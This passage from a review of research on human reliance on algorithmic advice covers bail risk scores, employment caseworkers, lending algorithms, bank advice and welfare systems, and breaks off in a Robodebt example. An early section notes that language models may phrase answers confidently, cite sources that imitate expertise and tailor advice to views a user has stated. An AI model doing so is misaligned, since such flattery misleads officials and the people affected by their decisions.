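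If officials record a provisional decision before seeing the score, the court can later count how often the score changed their minds and in which direction, which it cannot learn from the adherence rate alone.

### Advice from language models

Over-deference to language models is harder to measure because their answers can be partly right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that earlier research focused on tasks with clear standards of correctness. They also list features of language models that could encourage over-deference, including confident phrasing, citations that imitate expertise and a tendency to agree with the user. This tendency to agree could produce a new form of selective adherence because a model, unlike a risk score, may adapt its advice to a view the judge expressed in the question.

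Most experiments have tested ordinary users on questions with checkable answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Supporting explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, as in Bansal's experiment. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Sources and contradictions both gave users something to check, which fits the findings from the maze experiments.

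In an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions with help from a simulated AI search engine. When it expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. This remedy depends on the model expressing doubt when its answers are likely to be wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues report that language models do not do this reliably, and an invented fact stated confidently may be more persuasive if the model has expressed doubt elsewhere.

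A third approach is to make the advice slightly harder to get. In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024), some users had to click an extra button to see the model's answers on certain topics, and were reminded how their own expertise compared with the model's. They consulted the model less on those topics, with little effect on their accuracy, but also changed how often they consulted it on other topics. An agency that discouraged staff from using a model for legal questions might therefore also change how they use it for translations.

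These results suggest that sources are more useful than explanations. They apply less to a judge who receives a draft order, because the main risk there may be that the model left out an argument, and the judge could not discover the omission by checking the sources it lists.

### What the experiments leave out

Green and Chen's online participants judged 25 defendants and earned an average of $3.54. They had no one waiting for their decisions and no press coverage of their mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites evidence that complex tasks and time pressure can increase over-reliance, so experiments with short, simple cases may underestimate it. However, online participants can also rush, and in the experiment on rearrest predictions they spent less than 10 seconds on most cases.

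Career consequences could make officials more or less likely to follow algorithmic advice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* also cites a finding that people who have to answer for their decisions show less automation bias, which could apply to elected judges. But the effect presumably depends on what they have to answer for. Having to defend the accuracy of a decision gives a judge a reason to check the score, but a clerk who must justify only departures from a profile, as in Poland, has a reason to accept the profile.

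Green and Chen defend the use of laypeople on the grounds that judges show many of the same biases, that financial professionals are even more prone than laypeople to some of them, and that earlier experiments of this kind produced behaviour similar to that of real judges. This is a reasonable case for testing a tool on laypeople before a court adopts it, but a less convincing one for using the results to estimate the size of an effect in court, because Dutch citizens and civil servants responded very differently to the same task.

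Most experiments also last a single session. Officials use a tool for years, during which they may learn its weaknesses, stop noticing it or lose the skill to decide without it. Some experiments give participants immediate feedback, which courts offer very little of. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi attribute laypeople's good predictions in one well-known comparison with COMPAS to learning immediately whether each answer was right. People did considerably worse in experiments without such feedback.

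Finally, participants usually receive a short list of relevant facts. A judge also has police reports, victims' statements and the defendant's manner in court, some of which are informative and some misleading. This extra material can justify overriding a score or prompt a bad override, and it gives the judge more to weigh against the score. Lee and colleagues randomly varied which of two similarly accurate models scored 19,545 applications to an American university. Admissions officers also had essays, recommendation letters and school records to read, and they were not meaningfully more likely to admit an applicant when they saw the more favourable score.

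## Randomised trials inside courts, job centres and banks

A randomised field trial measures how a score influences officials' decisions by letting chance decide which real cases come with it. The cases with and without the score are then alike on average, even in respects nobody recorded, so a difference in decisions that is too large to be a fluke must come from the score. Comparing offices that use the score with offices that don't cannot establish this, because the offices may differ in other ways. Officials in a field trial also have their usual workload, evidence and worries about blame, unlike people judging short profiles online.

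Randomised trials inside courts, job centres and banks are rare, and they differ in what they vary. Some gave officials a score, others changed how freely or how well officials could disagree with a score, and one replaced people with software.

### A printout for half the defendants

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff in Dane County, Wisconsin, calculated PSA scores for everyone who had a first hearing after arrest. The judge received a printout only if the case number was even. The printout gave the scores, the age and criminal record used to calculate them, and a recommendation about bail. Only the clerk who assigned the numbers knew which one came next, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes described the defendant's job and family.

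*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed 1,891 cases from the first year. A signature bond releases a defendant who promises in writing to return to court.

| | Judge saw the PSA (948 cases) | Judge did not (943 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 705 (74%) | 705 (75%) |
| Smaller cash bail | 130 (14%) | 132 (14%) |
| Cash bail above $1,000 | 113 (12%) | 106 (11%) |
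| Defendant missed court | 282 (30%) | 276 (29%) |
| New criminal activity | 259 (27%) | 264 (28%) |

The judge's decisions matched the recommendation about 70 per cent of the time. This does not by itself show substantial deference, because decisions also became stricter as scores rose in cases where the judge never saw the scores. The judge evidently relied on many of the same facts that the tool used.

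The average effect may hide effects on women and men that cancel out. Women received a signature bond in 84 per cent of cases with the printout and 79 per cent without it, while the judge seemed to be stricter with high-scoring men when given the printout. Imai and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. Only 400 of the defendants were women, so the pattern may be due to chance.

Similar decisions overall could still be better or worse ones, if the score changed who received bail. The obstacle to measuring this is that nobody knows whether a person on cash bail would have returned to court without it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found a way round the problem. Random assignment means that both groups should contain the same share of people who would miss court if released on a signature. Every such person whom the judge releases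 is therefore one fewer among those on bail, and one more of the people on bail must be someone who would have come back anyway. This gives

change in unnecessary bail = change in share given cash bail + change in share released who then miss court

The unknown share cancels out when the two groups are compared. In the first-year counts, the share given cash bail was 0.4 percentage points higher with the printout, and the share who were released and then missed court was 0.2 points higher. Unnecessary bail therefore rose by about 0.6 points, and total errors by about 0.8. The margin of error with this many cases is roughly 7 points either way, so the trial found no detectable change in the error rate but could easily have missed a modest one. The method also assumes that the printout affected defendants only through the judge's decision.

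Comparing the judge with the score alone is harder, because the court never let the score decide. When the PSA recommended a signature bond but the judge set cash bail, researchers can't observe what would have happened under the signature bond, so they can only calculate a range of possible results. Ben-Michael and colleagues concluded that the PSA's recommendations alone generally did worse than the judge, whether or not the judge saw the printout. Imai and colleagues' analysis suggests this is because the recommendations were needlessly severe, unless the court considers a missed hearing or a new crime very harmful. The local chart that turns scores into recommendations may be more at fault than the scores themselves. A judge who always deferred would have made worse decisions, so the overrides in Dane County probably did some good.

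### Predictions that sent help to the wrong people

Employment offices in the Swiss canton of Fribourg wanted to identify early on who was at risk of long-term unemployment and give them more support. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) analyses a trial there with 86 caseworkers and 3,183 people who registered between October 2013 and February 2014. After the first meeting, the caseworker recorded details such as the person's motivation and estimated how long they would be out of work. Software combined these details with official records to make its own prediction. Caseworkers saw that prediction for a random half of their clients.

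The software's predictions were so poor that almost any reliance on such a system is over-deference. They explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, while the caseworkers' own estimates explained 3.3 per cent. When the software predicted that one person would stay unemployed 100 days longer than another, the real difference averaged 4 days.

Caseworkers who saw the predictions gave extra attention to people who already had good prospects. When the software predicted 90 days or less, showing the prediction to the caseworker raised the chance of a second meeting within 30 days by about 6 percentage points. When it predicted more than 180 days, showing the prediction made almost no difference. Clients with short predictions were also about 7 points more likely to find work within three months if their caseworker had seen the prediction. At 12 months,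 seeing a short prediction no longer had a clearly larger effect than seeing a medium one, so the meetings may mostly have brought forward jobs that people would have found anyway.

Arni and Körtner propose an explanation based on blame. Supervisors in these offices regularly review how long clients stay unemployed. Without a prediction, a caseworker can say that a slow case was a hard one, but a prediction of short unemployment makes that excuse less believable. The more familiar explanation, cream-skimming, where staff concentrate on easy clients to improve their results, seems less likely because caseworkers did not hold more early meetings with the clients they expected to find work quickly when the prediction stayed hidden.

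In the model, a caseworker expects a client to need *b* days to find work without extra help. The caseworker chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, which cuts the expected time to *b*(1 − *e*). The supervisor tolerates up to *κp* days, where *p* is the software's prediction and *κ* is a constant. The caseworker then tries to minimise

*αb*(1 − *e*) + (*β*/2)*e*² + blame

where *α* is the weight the caseworker gives to long unemployment and *β* is the cost of effort. Blame is a fixed amount, *γ*, if the expected time exceeds *κp*, and zero otherwise. The least effort that avoids blame is *e* = 1 − *κp*/*b*. Some invented cases show what this means if the supervisor's limit equals the prediction, so that *κ* = 1.

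| Software's prediction | Caseworker's expectation | Cut needed to avoid blame |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 100 days | None |
| 80 days | 100 days | 20% |
| 60 days | 100 days | 40% |
| 60 days | 300 days | 80% |

A second version of the model adds luck, so effort lowers the risk of blame but doesn't remove it. Effort is then most worthwhile when the caseworker's expectation is already close to the supervisor's limit. A caseworker like the one in the last row has little reason to try.

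Much of the data fits the model. When the software predicted 90 days or less and the caseworker agreed, seeing the prediction raised the chance of an early second meeting by about 13 percentage points. It had no effect when the software predicted 90 days or less but the caseworker expected 91 to 180. When the caseworker expected more than 180 days, the estimated increase was about 6 points, which the model does not predict, though this estimate is imprecise.

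The model also assumes that supervisors saw the predictions, and Arni and Körtner developed it to explain results they already had. A trial that hid the predictions from supervisors in some offices would test it properly. If the model is right, predictions and recommendations affect blame differently. A recommendation can protect the reputation of an official who follows it. A prediction doesn't tell the caseworker what to do, so it gives them no such protection, and the supervisor can use it to judge their decisions.

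### Lenders who could adjust the score

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested the effect of giving lenders more freedom to depart from a score. The 428 lenders were suppliers that let business customers pay later, not banks. All of them used Credit2B, a platform whose neural network scores customers on how likely they are to pay on time and recommends a credit limit. Many restricted their employees' departures from that limit. At the end of November 2018, a random half of the lenders got a slider for raising or lowering the limit, and an instruction to use it to apply their own expertise and private information.

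Lenders with the slider moved further from the recommended limits than the others. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, and did not lend more in total. Over the next two months, late payment fell by 13 per cent more in this group than in the control group. The improvement came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the network presumably had little data. The slider made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private ones with social media accounts.

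Where several lenders competed for the same customer, the slider led to worse payment records. Yet total orders rose by 68 per cent more among lenders who had it, so some may have knowingly accepted risk to win sales. The network predicts late payment but not future business, so a lender who overrides it to win a large order has not necessarily made a mistake.

The control group could also depart somewhat from the recommendations, so the trial compares more discretion with less, not people with a machine. The platform did not record use of the slider, so Costello and colleagues inferred it from the amounts lent. They did not register their analysis plan in advance, which makes the results for particular groups of borrowers less reliable than the overall result. Costello also sat on the platform's advisory board.

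### When disagreement with a loan algorithm helped

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, studied what helps loan evaluators disagree with an algorithm when they should. In the four versions of their field experiment, evaluators received either limited or rich information about applicants, and either saw the algorithm's rationale or did not. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, though the size of the improvement varied across the four versions.

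In an interview for Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu said that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the gains came from a fairly small number of corrections. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. Showing the rationale barely changed how often evaluators disagreed with the algorithm, but it made their overrides more selective and more often right, so an agency that counted only overrides would have missed the improvement.

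The explanations helped evaluators notice what Wang and colleagues call self-contradiction, when the algorithm's own reasons do not fit together, such as a rejection alongside a list of mostly favourable factors. In laboratory studies, explanations have often made people accept wrong answers as readily as right ones. They may have worked better here because the evaluators had something specific to check. The combined decisions reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing risky approvals.

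Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* reports a compatible result from a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators there improved when they had both a lot of information and the machine's explanations, and they showed less gender bias.

### A car lender that replaced its underwriters

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) found that software outperformed human underwriters at one of the ten largest American car lenders. In 2013 the company introduced software that could approve and price loans by itself. It kept its underwriters and randomly assigned about 2 million applications to them or to the software, which led to about 140,000 loans. The software's loans were 10.2 per cent more profitable, and their default rate was 6.8 per cent lower. Their interest rates were also 0.44 percentage points higher on average, so borrowers paid for some of the extra profit.

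Some of the human underwriters' failure came from incentives. The company restricted high-risk borrowers from borrowing more than 125 per cent of the car's value, and its underwriters had to compete for loans in auctions. They approved riskier borrowers just below the 125 per cent threshold and charged them less than the software did. After three years, the software's loans in that range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans.

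Incentives may not fully explain the software's advantage, because it was also larger for complex loans, such as those to people with low credit scores and high debts. In the published version (2025), Jansen and colleagues report that people and software performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans. Supporters of human underwriting would expect the opposite, since a person is supposed to be most useful when the file leaves out relevant information. But these underwriters handled applications from more than 4,000 dealerships and probably knew little about a borrower beyond the file.

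The company tested full automation, so the trial cannot show how its underwriters would have done with the software's advice and a right to override it.

### What a banker's approval does to advice

European law often requires a person to oversee automated decisions, partly to protect customers. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) examined how this oversight affects investment advice at a large German savings bank. First, 27 bankers each assessed ten personal loans as possible investments, once alone and once after seeing an AI system's estimate of the risk. The bankers made the final recommendations, which matched the system's 70 per cent of the time and were about 3 percentage points less accurate than the system alone, a difference that could be due to chance. This stage had no random assignment and too few bankers to detect a small benefit or harm.

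The randomised stage involved 130 of the bank's customers. Each could invest 100 euros in each of ten loans. They decided first without advice, then again after receiving it. A random third learned that the advice came from AI, and another third that it came from a banker working with AI. The rest learned only that it came from a banker, although that banker had also used AI.

For four of the loans, the AI and the banker with AI gave identical advice. Customers' final decisions agreed with that advice 79 per cent of the time when it came from the banker with AI and 68 per cent when it came from AI alone. Customers followed the banker with AI no more than the banker alone, so they do not seem to have reasoned that two advisers are better than one. Yang and colleagues' follow-up online experiment suggests that emotional trust in the human adviser explains the difference. The groups also received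 different descriptions, because only customers who knew about the AI were told its accuracy, but the online experiment used more uniform wording and found similar results.

The banker's involvement therefore made the advice more persuasive without making it measurably more accurate. Customers benefited because seven of the ten recommendations were right, but they would presumably have trusted bad advice more as well. A human reviewer who rarely catches errors can thus make customers more likely to follow bad advice, even though the review is supposed to protect them.

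### Two scores for the same applicant

The university trial by Lee and colleagues showed admissions officers a score from one of two models, chosen at random. Because college admissions decisions often have no right answer to check them against, the trial tested only whether the choice of score changed decisions. The researchers had trained one model on a single year of past applications and the other on two years, and the models' scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, differed for 73 per cent of applicants. No applicant received a score from a model that the researchers knew to be worse.

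Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. The data rule out an effect much larger than 1 point. Because the university admitted only 5.4 per cent of applicants, a 1-point effect would still be nearly a fifth of the average applicant's chance of admission.

Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, much as bail decisions in Dane County tracked scores that the judge could not see. Officers may have ignored the scores, or they may have taken them seriously but sensibly discounted small differences. The two scores differed by only about 1.5 steps on average, and the trial cannot distinguish between these explanations. The university also presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, not as a recommendation, so officers elsewhere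 might follow a score that is presented more firmly.

### Why discretion helped some lenders

Suppliers made better decisions when they had more freedom to depart from a score, while the Dane County judge did not measurably benefit from having one. The trials tested different changes, and none directly compared lenders with judges, so any explanation of the difference is an inference.

Private information is the best-supported explanation for why human judgment sometimes improves on an AI's recommendations. The slider helped with customers about whom the network had little information, and the car lender's underwriters, who probably had little information beyond the file, did worse than the software. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, reach a similar conclusion from a small-business lender's records, without random assignment. Loan officers there added more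 profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they had gathered more soft information, which is hard to record on a form. The judge in Dane County also had information that the PSA lacked, which may be why the judge's decisions were better than its recommendations.

Outcomes are also clearer in lending than in bail decisions. A supplier wants to be paid, and its accounts show whether it was. A judge has to weigh missed hearings and new crimes against needless bail, and never learns what a person in jail would have done if released. This makes it harder for judges to improve and for researchers to recognise a good override. Part of the contrast may therefore come from what the trials could measure.

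Quick feedback is a plausible factor, but there is less evidence for it because none of the trials varied it. Suppliers find out within weeks whether a customer has paid late, while a car loan can take years to go wrong. Caseworkers in Fribourg had fairly quick feedback, a clear outcome and better knowledge of their clients than the software, but they still directed effort towards the wrong people because of the predictions. Even well-informed staff may misuse a prediction under pressure from their supervisors' expectations.

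### How far the results reach

Most of these trials took place in a single institution, such as one county's court or one university. Much of the software is old or simple. The Fribourg predictions and the car lender's system date from 2013, and the PSA is a table of points. Officials in these trials never received a draft or summary from a language model, and written arguments might influence them more than a number does.

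The trials also tested one system at a time. An official who receives a risk score, a fraud warning and a machine-written summary might treat their agreement as confirmation, even if all three rely on the same faulty record.

In Dane County and Fribourg, the same people handled cases with and without the software's output. The PSA gives recent missed hearings more points than old ones, and a judge who learned this from the printouts could have applied it in the odd-numbered cases, which had no printout. The two groups of decisions would then look more alike, and the trial would understate the tool's influence. Researchers could avoid this by assigning whole courts at random, but they would need many courts.

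## Case records: when officials override and whether they are right to

Courts and agencies keep records of thousands of decisions, including many in which an official departed from a score. These records often cover more officials and longer periods than randomised trials do. But they don't contain what would have happened if the official had followed the system, which a researcher has to work out to judge an override.

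### What case records leave out

Suppose 100 defendants have the same risk score, and the tool recommends releasing all of them. A judge releases 60, of whom 12 (20 per cent) miss court, and jails the other 40. If those 40 were just as reliable, 8 of them would have missed court, and the judge chose no better than chance. If the judge noticed signs that they would flee, and 24 of them would have missed court, the judge chose much better than chance. The records are the same in both cases, because they contain outcomes only for people the judge released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

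Officials may also have aims besides prediction. Suppose a judge sentences two burglars, a 20-year-old with a 50 per cent risk of reoffending and a 45-year-old with a 30 per cent risk, and sends only the older one to prison. The judge may have known the risks and considered the younger burglar less blameworthy, though the decision looks like an error if the sole purpose of prison is to prevent crime. Researchers who overlook such aims can mistake a disagreement about values for a bad prediction, which is known as the omitted payoffs problem.

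Case records may also omit relevant facts. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, analysed 22,361 bail cases from Harris County, Texas. They looked for simple rules that fitted each of 21 magistrates' decisions. Depending on the magistrate, between 2 and 33 per cent of cases fitted none of the rules. When they read the files for a sample of these cases, every one involved a data error, a charge outside the county or a detail that the database did not include. The same gaps could make a sensible override look arbitrary, although the study was not about overrides.

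### Simulated gains in New York

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, estimated how much a machine learning model could improve bail decisions in New York City. Judges there could legally consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, which reduced the omitted payoffs problem. To deal with selective labels, the researchers relied on the random assignment of cases to judges. Lenient judges released many people whom stricter judges would have jailed, and those people's behaviour gave some indication of what defendants jailed by strict judges would have done if released. For people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried several assumptions about how they would have behaved.

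As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi recount, judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 per cent. They tended to release high-risk people facing minor charges and jail low-risk people facing serious ones. In simulations, following the model could have cut crime (measured mainly by missed hearings) by up to 24.7 per cent, or the jail population by up to 41.9 per cent. Even a model trained to imitate the judges did better than they did, so their inconsistency was probably part of the problem.

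These are the gains if the court follows the model in every case. Most courts instead give the score to a judge, who can disregard it.

### Effects that faded in Kentucky and Virginia

Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in bail cases in 2011. The share of people released without having to post bail soon rose by 13 percentage points, according to a 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, as reported by The Intercept (2020). By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared as judges returned to their old habits.

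*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found a similar decline in Virginia, where courts began using a risk tool in sentencing in the early 2000s. For non-violent felonies, the tool recommended keeping low-risk people out of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac compared people who scored just above and just below the cut-off. These people were otherwise nearly alike, so any sudden difference in their sentences should come from the recommendation. Those who narrowly qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of all those who qualified, and they seemed to use the tool less over time.

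The tool did not reduce the number of non-violent offenders behind bars, and there was no robust evidence that it reduced reoffending. One reason was that judges often spared young defendants, whose age gave them high risk scores. Adopting the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate in the published version of their study that following every recommendation would still have reduced incarceration overall.

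Leniency toward young defendants was a poor way to prevent crime, but it was not necessarily a mistake, because courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that judges are also reluctant to jail young people before trial. If so, Kleinberg's simulations may overstate how often judges misjudge risk.

Other departures are harder to defend. Racial gaps in sentencing grew in the courts where the tool had the most influence. This was partly because black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were more lenient towards high-scoring white defendants than towards black defendants with the same scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no such change statewide.

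### Judges who did worse than the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's tool, like the PSA, scores defendants from 1 to 6 on their risk of missing court and of being arrested again. It recommends detaining anyone who scores 6 for new arrests. Judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain, or 18 per cent of all cases.

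Judges differ in how many people they release, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 80 per cent of defendants, the algorithm would release the 80 per cent with the lowest scores. The judge had jailed some of those people, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. Because cases reached the judges almost at random, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate for low-scoring defendants against the misconduct of those released, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100 per cent.

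The rate of misconduct, meaning a missed hearing or a new arrest, was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. An estimated 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, a figure that Angelova and colleagues repeat in the journal version. About 69 per cent did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

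The study's averages show how judges could do worse than random release. Of every 1,000 defendants, the judges released about 830, and about 132 of those missed court or were rearrested. Releasing all 1,000 would have led to an estimated 147 such cases. The 170 people the judges jailed would therefore have added only 15, a lower rate than among those they released. But the estimate of 147 has a margin of error of about 20 either way, so the comparison with random release is much less certain than the comparison with the algorithm.

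The 10 per cent of judges who outperformed the algorithm overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants with similar records and scores. They seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked.

| | Judges likelier to beat the algorithm | Other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Aggravating facts noted by pretrial staff | Gave them more weight | Gave them too little weight |
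| An address in another state | Gave it less weight | Gave it too much weight |
| Conditions of release | More often ordered treatment or counselling | More often set money bail |
| After another defendant's arrest for a serious violent crime | Changed their decisions less | Jailed more low-risk people |
| Factors they rated as important in a survey | Mental health, drug use and finances | Demographic factors such as race |

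A judge's performance in earlier cases predicted performance in later ones, so the differences between judges were not just luck. But the estimates are too imprecise to identify the best individual judges reliably, and a court could not easily use them to decide who may override. Experience and political affiliation did not predict success, but judges who had been police officers were less likely than others to be in the better group.

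Angelova and colleagues also tested whether aims that the study had ignored could explain the judges' poor results. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its social cost, about 90 per cent of the judges still did worse than the algorithm. Judges who predicted misconduct better also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release, so concern for racial fairness does not explain the other judges' poor results.

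These findings seem to conflict with the Dane County trial, in which the judge did better than the PSA's recommendations. But those recommendations were probably too severe, and severity could not affect Angelova and colleagues' comparison because they held the release rate constant. The judges they studied also usually decided from a written report before hearing from the defendant or the lawyers, so they had less chance to learn information the tool lacked.

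### Swedish caseworkers with two aims

Job centres, unlike bail judges, have to choose between helping the people in most need and getting as many people as possible into work. Suppose a training programme would raise one jobseeker's chance of finding work from 20 to 25 per cent and another's from 50 to 70 per cent. An agency that puts need first will train the first jobseeker, while one that wants the most people in work will train the second.

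The Swedish Public Employment Service uses software that predicts each person's chance of finding a job and recommends either a programme or an independent job search. In *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) applied Angelova and colleagues' method to the agency's records from 2022, when the booking system assigned jobseekers to caseworkers more or less at random.

If programmes go to the people who need them most, those left to search for work alone should be the most likely to find it. Employment among people searching alone was 1.3 percentage points lower under the caseworkers' choices than it would have been under the algorithm's. Only 20 per cent of caseworkers did better than the algorithm on this measure.

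Poor prediction seems to be only part of the explanation. Caseworkers had to record why they departed from certain recommendations. When they let someone search for work alone because of good job prospects, their choices were better than random. Rambjer concludes that they were also pursuing other aims. Yet the overrides did not raise employment, the agency's other official goal, and seem to have lowered it.

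Fairness may have been one of those aims. The algorithm recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their job prospects as a group warranted, and caseworkers shifted some of those places to natives. Employment among natives then fell, while immigrants' employment did not change. Officials who override an algorithm may therefore be pursuing an aim other than prediction, even when the people they favour end up no better off.

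### When the score itself was wrong

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to test whether staff notice wrong scores. Hotline workers there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool estimates how likely each child is to be removed from home or reported again, and displays the highest result as a score from 1 to 20. If the removal score is 18 or more, workers need a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

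For a time, the database wrongly returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. For *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. They report that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The workers' decisions had changed noticeably after the county introduced the tool, so they were not ignoring it.

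This is unusually good evidence against automation bias, because the workers did not know that researchers would later check the scores. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, so a low score for a family with a long history might have seemed odd. But many of the errors were small. A score also counted as wrong if it differed from what the tool should have displayed, whatever later happened to the child. Workers would probably find a flaw in the formula harder to notice, since there would be no correct version to compare it with.

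Officials may also correct some errors more readily than others. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research on Maryland, where people miscalculated some recommended sentences. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were too low and discount those that were too high.

### Recommendations as protection from blame

An official may follow a recommendation because of the information in it or because following it protects their reputation. Kentucky's reform helps to separate these two reasons, because judges there had risk scores before they had recommendations. According to *Algorithmic Help*, an article in the economics research newsletter Plausibly Exogenous (2023), judges began to receive recommendations in June 2011, but only for defendants whose scores fell below a cut-off.

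Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to measure the effect of adding a recommendation to a prediction. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Albright considers the results consistent with judges facing less liability for a mistake when the algorithm had recommended leniency.

In an invented example, a judge expects four times as much blame for releasing someone who then commits a crime as for jailing someone who would have behaved. To minimise expected blame, the judge releases only people whose risk of committing a crime is below 20 per cent. If a recommendation to release halves the blame for a bad release, that limit rises to 33 per cent. The judge would then release a defendant with a 25 per cent risk, although the judge's estimate of the risk has not changed.

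Judges may have followed the recommendation because it gave them reputational cover, but they may also have read it as a statement of state policy or found it easier to accept a default. Albright's data cover the judges' decisions but not how much blame they expected.

For sex offences, Virginia's sentencing tool could only authorise longer sentences for high-risk people, yet average sentences fell after courts adopted it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges politically when they were lenient.

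The cover that recommendations give judges can also have unequal effects. In an earlier version of the Kentucky study, Albright (2023) found that recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because some judges followed them more than others did. A court that introduces the same recommendation rule for everyone could therefore end up treating people less equally.

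*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022), by Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess, models officials who suffer more for a mistake if they made it by departing from a recommendation. They might face an audit, public criticism or their own regret. As a result, they follow recommendations more often, sometimes even when their own information points the other way. The paper concludes that, under certain conditions, designers should issue a recommendation less often if departing from it becomes riskier for the official. A court that required written reasons for ignoring advice to detain might therefore reserve that advice for clearer cases.

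Elections change how much blame judges face. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges running for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct rates barely changed, so the increased adherence under public scrutiny did not make decisions noticeably more accurate. This fits the idea that judges follow recommendations to protect themselves from blame, but they may also have become harsher towards risky defendants regardless of the recommendation.

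### How far the findings on judges reach

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review concludes that risk tools have had at most modest effects on judges and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. It cites frequent overrides, the lack of a detectable effect in Dane County and the declining influence of Virginia's tool.

Some effects are larger, however. The review cites an analysis of 22 observational studies, in which the odds of incarceration were 37 per cent lower when courts used risk tools. If courts would otherwise incarcerate half of defendants, that would reduce the share to about 39 per cent. The evidence was rated as weak in the analysis because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

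Officials can also rely heavily on a recommendation in particular cases even when its average effect is small. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the cut-off where the recommendation changed from release to detain. A judge who jails someone because their score is just over a cut-off may be relying on the recommendation more than the small difference in risk warrants. Officials can also override recommendations often and still defer to them too much.

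The review's conclusion is still reasonable for American judges who use simple scores. Most of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study would have made better predictions by following the algorithm more closely, so their main problem was relying on it too little.

The conclusion is less certain elsewhere. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi did not search the literature systematically, and they covered mainly English-language studies from 2010 to 2025, most of them from the United States. American judges also have more independence than many officials. Polish clerks, for example, rarely changed the profiles their software produced, but Swedish caseworkers departed from their algorithm often enough to make its results worse.

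The review also excludes systems that summarise documents or draft text. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose risk assessment partly because its outcomes are comparatively clear, such as whether a defendant came to court.

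## Official inquiries into welfare systems that wrongly accused claimants

Welfare agencies in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan used software to help find overpayments and fraud. They wrongly accused tens or hundreds of thousands of people, and continued after their own staff lawyers had objected. Inquiries and lawsuits later forced the agencies to hand over internal documents, so researchers can trace who knew about the errors and what they did.

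### How Robodebt turned irregular wages into debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. Entitlement depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records, which came from employers, might give only a total for the financial year. The scheme's software spread that total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

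Suppose someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and lawfully claims benefits for the next 13. To keep the sums simple, assume a full benefit of A$600 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
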